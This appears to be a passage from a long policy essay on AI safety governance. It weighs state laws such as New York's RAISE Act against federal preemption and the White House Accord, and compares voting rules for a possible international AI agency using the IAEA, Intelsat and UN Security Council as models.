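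Revenue thresholds also leave a gap, because a laboratory with billions in funding and no product could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer. RAISE Act 2.0 would instead cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. Spending seems a better measure than revenue, because the danger a company poses depends on the models it builds, not on its sales. A developer could still fall below any financial threshold if training became cheap enough.

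The hardest objection to answer is that regulators know less than the companies. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it six weeks before the law took effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Officials like these will depend heavily on what developers tell them, and the developers may not know either. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

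One remedy is to require companies to admit outside experts. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. RAISE Act 2.0 would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits, delayed until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

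An international agency, like a national regulator, would have to compete with developers for the same few experts. It might have an advantage in pooling them, since most countries couldn't staff their own office. But someone has to train the first inspectors, and a national regulator with a developer nearby is well placed to do it.

### Conflicting rules and the federal override

Companies complain that they will have to obey different state laws, but so far the differences are manageable. A developer that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and New York copied most of California's definitions. Both states can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. But more laws are coming, including Illinois's SB 315 in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If one state requires a safety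 measure that another forbids, a developer cannot satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its attempts. In December 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

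None of this is a statute, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His organisation says the FTC has no such authority either. Butler is right about the executive order, because it can tell government lawyers to sue, but a court has to decide whether a state law conflicts with federal law.

Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI has also challenged a California law that makes companies disclose their training data, arguing that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. That argument would be harder to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because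 both let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

Congress could settle the matter by overriding state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. It would probably block the examiners in RAISE Act 2.0.

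On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the federal law override only weaker state laws, so states could keep those that protected people better. This would preserve the states' freedom to experiment, but companies would still face different rules, and someone would have to decide which laws were "more protective". A state law that required faster incident reports but no outside audits might be stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

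Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), so Trahan's version has a better chance than it did in the summer. President Trump could still veto it. Unless a federal statute passes or a court rules against the states, SB 53 remains in force and large developers must register in New York by 1 January.

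## The case against a global body

Many supporters of national law see it as a step towards international rules, which the Trump administration rejects. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also said that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

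Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked for international safeguards at the same meeting (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). In February, Kratsios had told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

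Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with allies on particular security threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Trump partly denies that there is a danger to govern. He told the Assembly that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone had said the same about global warming. That is a poor argument. As Borenstein points out, the 2018 UN climate report that Trump had in mind did not predict that everyone would die. Even if it had, a mistake about the climate would be very weak evidence about AI, and some of the people warning about AI build it themselves. The better arguments against a global body don't depend on Trump's view of the risk, and can be accepted by someone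 who takes the danger seriously.

### Answering to voters

If an elected government regulates AI badly, voters can replace it. In November 2026, Americans voted the president's party out of control of both chambers of Congress, and federal AI law may change as a result. Voters could not remove the director of a world agency. A citizen who thought one of its rules foolish would have to persuade their own government, which would then have to persuade many others, including some that have never held a free election.

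The best reply is that about 96% of the people whom American AI can harm have no vote in American elections. If someone uses a model trained in California to attack a hospital in Brazil, Brazilians cannot punish the officials who let the developer release it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI beyond human control was a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). An agency in which Brazil had even one vote would be slightly more accountable to Brazilians than the US government is.

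American voters don't have much control either. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. But people choose a president for many reasons, and companies can influence a president in other ways. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Secrecy also makes it hard for voters to judge policy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected that the government was keeping its process for reviewing frontier models confidential.

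The accountability argument is strong against an agency that writes binding rules by majority vote. It is much weaker against one that only inspects and reports, because governments still decide what to do next.

### Slow treaties and early mistakes

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says that many of the UN's procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The IAEA took forty years to develop its inspection powers, and the AI agency Christoph proposes would need five to seven years to start work. But the White House signed an agreement with six companies on 29 September, and the companies' first deadlines fall 93 days later.

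Supporters of a treaty can reply that governments could agree on the aims and leave the details to a technical body that updates the limits, as MIRI's draft does. This would help after the treaty took effect, but it would not shorten the first negotiation by much. The White House moved quickly partly because it did not have to get anyone to accept a penalty. The slowness of a treaty is a good reason to pass national laws in the meantime, but not to put off the negotiation, which would then finish even later.

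A global rule would also spread any mistake in it to every country. Christoph's compute threshold would have covered GPT-3 in 2020, and if every country had adopted it, none could have shown that the restriction was pointless. Separate national rules let governments compare results. This works well when the country that makes a mistake bears most of the harm, as it would if it taxed or overregulated its own companies, but badly if one country's mistake could release a model that nobody can recall. Giving a global rule an expiry date, such as the five years in Finke's proposal, would limit the damage if the rule were bad.

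Strict rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the fee would be less than 0.1% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $30 billion, but 20% for a start-up with a turnover of $100 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California largely does, but a small company may still build something dangerous. Self-regulation has the same problem, because the companies that signed the White House agreement will write safety standards themselves at regular meetings where smaller rivals have no seat.

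### Losing to a state that does not hold back

If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting military advantage, a democracy that slows down might hand that advantage to a dictatorship. This is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone. An international treaty is supposed to make the rival slow down too, so the objection applies to a treaty only if the rival could cheat.

How much cheating a government should tolerate depends on what it expects from a race. Suppose, for illustration, that a government counts a global catastrophe as 100 units of harm and losing the race as 50, and that a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by four-fifths.

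| | Worried government | Confident government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a race | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of losing the race | 30% | 10% |
| Expected harm from racing | 10 + 15 = 25 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Expected harm from catastrophe under a treaty | 2 | 0.2 |
| Highest acceptable chance that a rival cheats and wins | 23 ÷ 50 = 46% | 5.8 ÷ 50 ≈ 12% |

The worried government should sign an agreement even if inspectors would miss a lot, but the confident one should sign only if they would probably catch a cheat in time. Trump's position is close to the confident government's. He told the UN that America was winning the race, and he has called the existential threat a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His refusal makes sense given those beliefs, but it would make less sense if inspections became more reliable, even if he never changed his mind about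 the risk.

### A body that could stop AI everywhere

The strongest objection is that a global authority might abuse its power. To stop forbidden training anywhere, it would have to find every large cluster, learn what each one was running and be able to cut off the owner. Whoever controlled the authority could use the same powers to shut down a political opponent's systems or exempt a friend's. If it also ran the only frontier AI project, no government might be strong enough to resist it.

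A national government can do similar things, but people can sometimes leave the country, and rival countries can show that another policy works better. Under a single world authority, there would be nowhere else to go. Some parts of the proposals give reason to worry, such as the emergency powers of three officials in Christoph's agency and the monitoring of researchers under MIRI's agreement.

One reply is to separate the powers. Inspectors need not own any models, and a different group can punish the violations they find. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. Its record is reassuring about inspectors, but less so about a body that can enforce a halt against a state that objects, because such a body needs enforcement powers that the IAEA lacks.

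Supporters can also point out that power may become concentrated without a global body. If one company or government builds superintelligence first, everyone else may have to live with its decisions. Amodei and Altman both asked the Security Council to prevent this. National power over AI can also be abused. Roytburg reports that Trump boasted in September of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. Roytburg also reports that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic can at least challenge the government in an American court. A global authority would need an equally independent court before anyone could safely give it comparable power.

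The fear of a world authority is a strong objection to a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI, or to a halt enforced by policing research, but a weak one to an agency that inspects data centres and publishes its findings.

### What the United States offers instead

According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a July 2025 executive order on exports aims to get American AI technologies, standards and governance models used worldwide. The White House calls its alternative to global governance "real AI sovereignty" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). A country that bought American chips and models could run them on its own soil under its own laws, but its sovereignty would be limited because it would still depend on Washington for the next generation of them.

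At home, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that involves federal agencies in the development of frontier models before their release. Agencies will use classified tests to decide which models the process covers, and the National Security Agency will make the final decision, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). But developers take part voluntarily. Under a clause quoted by the news site NOTUS, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

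### The White House Accord

The main commitments by companies are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI (in December the White House listed his company as SpaceX). The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) also signed. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

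Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text, in which the companies promise "four layers of controls and audits". The text set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists them.

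| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
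| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is a sensible structure, and banks use something similar. Its weakness is that the auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with a weak control passes if the control works as designed. The company also chooses the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. Stan adds that no date is set for the auditors to finish, so a developer could meet the 31 December auditing deadline by signing a contract.

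A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump told reporters that the agreement was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government could still criticise a company that broke its word, or threaten to use other powers against it. A developer could give the promises legal force by copying them into its California safety framework. Otherwise, the Accord's value depends on how reliably the companies keep voluntary commitments.

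The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They disagree with the administration about how much is left to do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

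### The Paris declaration

Governments can cooperate more closely than this without creating an agency. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with companies and civil society groups (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The ten companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The United States, China, Britain and Germany were not on that day's list, nor were Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but others can still join.

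The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This goes further than the Accord, whose auditors report to the companies' boards. If two governments tested the same model and got different results, outside researchers could see the disagreement and try to explain it.

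They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent outside evaluation. The declaration creates no inspectorate or governing board. Existing networks of experts would make test methods comparable, and each government would remain responsible for the developers under its authority. Opponents of a global body could accept nearly all of this, because it gives nobody outside a country power over the companies inside it.

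That arrangement also limits what the declaration can achieve. The EU's AI Act already gives regulators in France and the Netherlands binding rules to apply. The American federal government has no equivalent for frontier models, so Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to obey national standards that mostly do not exist yet in their home country.

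## Who would hold the seats, votes and vetoes

An agency with powers of its own would need voting rules, unlike the Paris declaration, which leaves each government in control of its own developers. How the agency acted would depend heavily on those rules. Suppose inspectors suspect that a company is training a forbidden model in Texas and ask to enter the data centre. If every member state has one vote, a majority can let them in even if the United States objects. If a country's votes depend on how much compute it has, the United States may be able to block the inspection alone, and with a veto it certainly can. If the treaty leaves the decision to technical staff, the inspectors could arrive the same day.

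Existing bodies and the main proposals for AI differ widely on this:

| Body | Who votes | What an important decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 states, one vote each | A majority (two-thirds for the budget) | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, one vote each | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
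| Intelsat, 1964 terms | Members, by expected use | The largest member's votes plus 12.5% | The United States |
| Intelsat, 1973 terms | Governors, by actual use, up to 40% each | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | Nobody |
| International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), draft | Council of 15 states, one vote each | A majority | Nobody |
| MIRI's later agreement | The United States and China | Both | Either |
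| Forethought's joint project | Countries, by shares owned | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | The United States |

### One state, one vote

Small countries gain most from equal votes. In the IAEA's General Conference, Palau, with about 18,000 people, has as many votes as India. No member has a veto, although a third of the members can block an amendment, a budget or the suspension of a member. But on most questions the IAEA's Statute lets the Conference only make recommendations. The ISIA's Conference would have more power, because it would set overall policy as well as adopt the budget.

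Bodies in which every member has a vote can be very slow to change their own treaties. ITSO, the intergovernmental organisation that has supervised the Intelsat company since its privatisation, needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting for substantive decisions. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026), its members approved an amendment in March 2007 to protect their shared satellite orbits. The amendment did not take effect until January 2017 (ITSO (2025)).

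The IAEA's Board gives its members equal votes but guarantees seats to the strongest nuclear states. Each year the outgoing Board chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region that the ten leave out. The Conference elects another 22. If all 35 vote, 18 can decide most questions. If only the quorum of 24 attends, 13 votes could be enough.

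Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, describes seven decades of argument over seats on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1956 Belgium, a leading producer of nuclear raw materials, claimed that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The Netherlands could make the same argument for a seat in an AI agency, since nobody else can make ASML's chipmaking machines. At the same session, India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Egypt thought that countries claiming to be superior in atomic energy should have to prove it.

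Egypt's point is even more important for AI. Governments could rank one another by chips, developers or the test scores of their best models, and get a different list each time. The list would also go out of date quickly, and amending the agency's rules to keep up could take years. The IAEA's members adopted an amendment in 1984 to make room for China, and it took effect only in 1990.

A larger reform has made less progress. In 1999 the members agreed to enlarge the Board, but the amendment takes effect only if two-thirds of them individually accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. The amendment will never take effect if recent rates continue, because Mayhew's figures show one new acceptance a year since 2017, while the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025 as more states joined.

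The Statute divides the elected seats among regional groups, and twelve members cannot stand for election because they belong to none of them. The groups do not have to admit anyone. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than thirty years and succeeded in 2025, after announcing that it would run against the Philippines for a seat. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by assigning every party to a region when it joins.

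### Weighted votes

Countries that supply most of the money or technology usually want more votes. Weighted voting gives them more power, but a country's share of the power can differ greatly from its share of the votes.

Suppose five members hold 52%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 8% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, the first member decides everything alone. If a decision needs 67%, the first member needs the support of the second, the third, or both the fourth and fifth. It can still block any decision, because the others hold only 48% between them.

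The Banzhaf index measures each member's power by how often its vote is decisive across all the combinations of members that could pass a decision. A vote is decisive if the decision would fail without it. If a decision needs 67% of the votes, there are 13 winning combinations. The first member is decisive in all 13, the second and third in three each, and the fourth and fifth in one each. The first member therefore has 52% of the votes but 13 of the 21 decisive votes, or about 62% of the power.

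| Rule | Winning combinations, out of 32 | First member's power | Power of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 | 100% | None |
| 67% | 13 | 62% | 14%, 14%, 5% and 5% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 20% | 20% each |

The 67% rule looks like a good compromise. It gives the smaller members more than a third of the power and removes only three of the sixteen ways to pass a decision, whereas unanimity removes fifteen. The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real alliances make some more likely than others. If the second and third members always voted together, the first member's power would fall to 50%.

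In Forethought's joint project, the United States would hold 52%, like the first member in the example, which would be enough for ordinary decisions. The other eight founders would share 15% between them, 10% would be set aside for outside countries, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, but it is unclear whether the rule counts all shares or only those that carry votes. The two differ because companies that buy shares get no votes, and the outside countries apparently get none either. If the rule counts all shares, the United States and the other eight founders have 67% between them, barely enough. If the eight had equal shares, any one of them could block a major decision until other countries had bought in. If the rule counts only voting shares, the United States' 52% of all shares would initially give it 78% of the votes, enough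 to make even major decisions alone. It would lose that power only when other voters held more than 26% of all shares.

The allies' real protection is therefore the second condition, that two-thirds of the founders agree. The United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, however few shares they had. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so allies should refuse to sign unless the condition is added.

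Intelsat's negotiators drafted their rules more carefully. The 1964 terms, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61.0% of the votes. (Forethought's figure of 60.1% appears to be a slip.) New members could receive at most 17% of the total, with the original members' shares reduced proportionally. The US share therefore could not fall below 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), which preserved its majority.

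Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5%. The European members together held 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the United States could not go ahead if all the Europeans refused. For some of these decisions, including satellite launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days. Europe could then delay a launch but not stop it if the other three countries sided with the United States. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on including those three as a counterweight to Europe. It also reports that members made most decisions unanimously, as one would expect when they all knew how a vote would end.

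Intelsat's permanent terms, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, took away the American veto. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. The United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, because the others had only 60%. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their voting weight, so the United States needed three others to block one. Intelsat's cap applied to each governor separately and worked, but Christoph's 40% cap applies to coalitions and would paralyse his AI agency.

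Intelsat also recalculated each year how large a share a member needed for its own seat. That would suit AI much better than the IAEA's method, because seats could change without an amendment as countries moved ahead or fell behind. But if votes depended on compute, governments would have an incentive to build more data centres to gain influence over safety rules.

### Small councils and vetoes

A small council can meet within hours, but a veto can stop it from acting. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting no, even if the decision is to take enforcement action against that member. By the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member has about 1.7%.

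The ISIA draft on the website If Anyone Builds It models its 15-member Executive Council on the UN Security Council, but without the veto. The Security Council's five permanent members would have seats, and the agency's Conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote. Eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to the United States or China, even if all five permanent members objected.

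MIRI's later agreement goes to the other extreme, with a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council can invite other parties to join debates and can show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the agreement is easier to adapt if fewer states have to approve a change. If each member independently vetoed one proposal in ten, a council of two would approve 81% of proposals, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%.

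The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members disagree. In the Security Council, a deadlock usually leaves an offender unpunished. Under MIRI's agreement, a deadlock over raising the compute limits leaves the existing strict limits in force, so the veto favours caution. But a veto could also weaken inspections, because the agreement's own Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. Unless the treaty exempts these from the requirement for consensus, each superpower could keep inspectors out of its own sites. The simplest solution is to let either superpower order an inspection without giving the other the right to refuse.

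### Leaving decisions to technical staff

Technical staff can act faster than any council. Under both MIRI drafts, the Director-General could act alone in an emergency to change the compute limits for thirty days. The ISIA's council would seek consensus for 24 hours on whether to keep the change, then decide by majority vote. Under the later agreement, however, either superpower could let the change lapse. A final treaty should prevent a director from reissuing the same order when it expires.

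Delegation benefits countries without their own experts, as long as they can trust the staff, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the director. The IAEA's Board appoints its Director General for four years with the Conference's approval, and governments promise not to try to influence the staff. Appointing or recalling the ISIA's director would take two-thirds of its council, or ten votes if all 15 members voted. In MIRI's later agreement, both superpowers would have to agree, so either could protect a director the other wanted to dismiss. If they could not agree on a successor, nobody would have the emergency powers.

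The technical body in that agreement could also order a developer to pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. But each superpower can veto the body's decisions, apparently including these orders, so a government could block a pause on its own developer. Staff can be independent only if the countries they regulate cannot overrule them case by case. A council could reasonably be allowed to change the general rules and replace the director, but not to cancel a particular pause.

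### Who casts a country's vote

None of these rules determines who speaks for a country. The IAEA's Statute gives each member one delegate in the Conference and leaves the choice to that member's government. In most democracies the executive appoints a diplomat or official as the delegate, issues their instructions and can recall them at any time. Parliament usually votes on the treaty once, at ratification. In the United States the Senate also confirms ambassadors, but it does not tell them how to vote.

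A government can give its seat to a company. Intelsat's 1964 terms let each state appoint a "communications entity, public or private" to represent it, and the United States chose COMSAT. The president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors, telephone and other carriers chose six, and public shareholders chose six. This private company cast 61% of the votes in an organisation created by treaty. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a government could let its leading developer vote on the rules for developers. Forethought's draft doesn't let companies vote, which seems wise.

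When a government changes, the treaty still binds the country, but the new government can send a different delegate or new instructions. Equal votes limit how much such a change in one country affects an agency's decisions. In the joint project, an American election could reverse every ordinary decision. In the ISIA's council, where votes are equal, one country changing its vote would alter the result about one time in five if the other 14 members were each as likely to vote yes as no.

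An election may also leave the same person instructing a country's delegate. If the opposition won Congress halfway through a president's term, the president would still instruct the American delegate for another two years. Legislators could demand more control, as in Denmark, where a parliamentary committee gives ministers a mandate before they negotiate important EU laws. A national law could similarly require a delegate to get parliament's approval before voting to release a model's weights or raise a compute limit.

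No parliament can hold a serious debate within the ISIA's 24 hours, so in an emergency the delegate could vote first and need parliament's approval later to continue the measure. Citizens' assemblies and polls could show a delegate what the public wants, but the delegate would still answer to the executive.

### Should non-democracies have equal votes?

The IAEA treats its members as equals whether or not they hold free elections, and the Soviet Union belonged from the start. The practical argument for doing the same with AI is that rules would be of little use unless they bound China, which is unlikely to obey rules it has no vote on. Limiting votes to democracies would also require someone to decide which countries qualify. A list of democracies would be more contentious than a list of which countries belong to which region, and IAEA members have not managed to agree on the regional list.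 Some officials told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft would be too politically sensitive.

The argument against giving each country an equal vote is that a dictator's delegate does not represent the country's people. This problem is more obvious if votes are allocated by population, because China's government would cast about 17% of the world's votes without facing an election. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends a coalition of democracies with fixed voting power, and rejects both one person, one vote and one country, one vote. Forethought expects democratic governments to be more willing to reflect, compromise and trade.

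Its list of founders doesn't follow this principle closely. India and Brazil hold competitive elections but are not on it, because Forethought chose America's closest intelligence allies and countries that supply chip technology. Forethought left out China because it assumed the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. China could still buy voting shares later, and if it bought all 23% on sale, it would have more votes than the eight founders other than the United States combined. The founders could refuse to admit China, but a rich dictatorship that they did admit would have far more influence than a poor democracy.

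I think voting rights should depend on what the organisation does. An inspectorate needs the countries that have the chips, and a vote on inspection rules gives China no new weapon. In a joint project that owns a superintelligence, a vote could let a government help decide what the system values and who may use it. If a government that doesn't face elections chose badly, its citizens could not vote it out. This is a good reason to restrict voting in such a project to governments that can lose elections, even though it makes rivalry with China harder to manage.

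### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, but an AI disaster could still reach them. Under MIRI's later agreement, they would have to accept limits they could not vote on. In the joint project, only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Forethought's *Article Series* proposes giving excluded countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty instead. Reassurances would protect these countries less than votes, because the countries that gave them could change their minds.

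The developers' home countries can object that others would vote for strict rules because they would not bear the losses. Both sides have a point. Suppose a new model would bring 100 units of benefit to the country that builds it and an expected harm of 2 units to each of 100 other countries. If only the builder votes, the model goes ahead, although the total expected harm is 200 units. If the benefit were 300 units, it would exceed the harm, but the other countries would block the model if every country had one vote.

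The builder could solve the second problem by paying each of the others slightly more than 2 units, which is a good argument for combining votes with a share of the profits. But payments work only for harms that money can make up for, and no payment would compensate a country for a catastrophe that destroyed it.

Some existing rules give weaker countries a say without giving them control. Intelsat's permanent terms let five or more small investors from one region share a governor, however little they had invested, with up to five such seats in all. A treaty could require two majorities to loosen a safety limit, one of votes weighted by AI capacity and one of countries. Tightening a limit in an emergency could require only one of them. Countries that have no developers but bear the risk could then refuse to accept more of it, without being able to run the industry. The United States and China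 might not accept this arrangement.

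## How citizens could be represented

Giving Kenya a vote in an AI agency would give Kenyans little control over it. They elect a government, which appoints a delegate. The delegate may help elect a council, which appoints a director, who manages the inspectors. Few Kenyans would choose a president based on how the country's delegate would vote on compute limits, so the government could trade the delegate's vote for something else.

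Companies can reach international bodies more directly than citizens can. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the Security Council in person in September 2026, and no parliament has a seat there. *In the Loop* (Perrigo, 2025) describes an invite-only meeting in Sweden where 18 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD and other organizations discussed how advanced AI would change the "social contract" between workers, governments and companies.

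### What would make an agency legitimate

Political theorists call an institution legitimate if it has a right to make rules, so that people have a reason to obey even a rule they would have voted against. They disagree about where this right comes from. John Locke thought it came from the consent of the governed. Others think it comes from fair procedure, which means that the people affected get a hearing, officials give reasons, and someone independent hears appeals. Still others judge an institution by its results, and would accept one that solves a problem people couldn't solve without it.

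An AGI agency could claim citizens' consent only indirectly, through their governments. When an elected parliament ratifies a treaty, its voters have consented in a weak sense, though most may never have heard of it. A dictator's signature is little evidence of what the people want. People in countries that stay out have not consented at all, yet MIRI's agreement would normally stop them from buying AI chips.

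The agency's good results would take years to show. If no catastrophe happened, supporters and critics would disagree about whether the inspectors had prevented one or there had never been any danger. Meanwhile, everyone could see the harm done if the agency delayed a medical model.

That leaves fair procedure, which the agency could offer from its first day if governments wrote it into the treaty. It would help most where consent is weakest, because someone who has never voted in a free election could still read the agency's reasons and file a complaint.

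### Parliaments and an elected chamber

Besides approving a treaty, national parliaments can summon ministers and investigate. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which found that patchy laws left some people harmed by AI without redress, and that developers could too easily pass liability on to the businesses using their systems. The government had two months to respond. But a British committee can't make the director of an international agency answer its questions.

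An assembly of legislators from many countries could represent citizens if the agency's treaty provided for one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has such an assembly, made up of national MPs. In June 2026, the assembly urged governments to ratify the organisation's AI convention (Council of Europe, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI*, 2026), but it could not require them to do so.

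The European Parliament shows how such an assembly can grow. It began in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments, and voters first elected it directly in 1979. Over the next thirty years it won an equal say with governments on most EU laws, and it amended the AI Act before passing it. But turnout in the 2024 election was only 51%, and a member from Malta represents about a ninth as many people as one from Germany.

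A world chamber would be much harder to elect. Some member states don't hold free elections, so their governments would in effect appoint their representatives. An assembly of national MPs would have the same weakness, but it would cost little, could start at once, and could at least question the director in public.

### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite a large random sample of people, then select a group from the volunteers that roughly matches the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject for several days and vote on recommendations. Three assemblies have dealt with AI in this way:

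| Assembly | Members and selection | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian presidency of the EU, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot across Belgium | Views on the future of AI in the EU | The European Parliament passed the AI Act while the panel was still at work |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, from 7,000 random addresses | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Advisory; a university ran it |
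| Snohomish County, Washington State, 2026 | 29 people, from thousands of invitations | 35 recommendations, including a human oversight board | The county council recognised the work in July |

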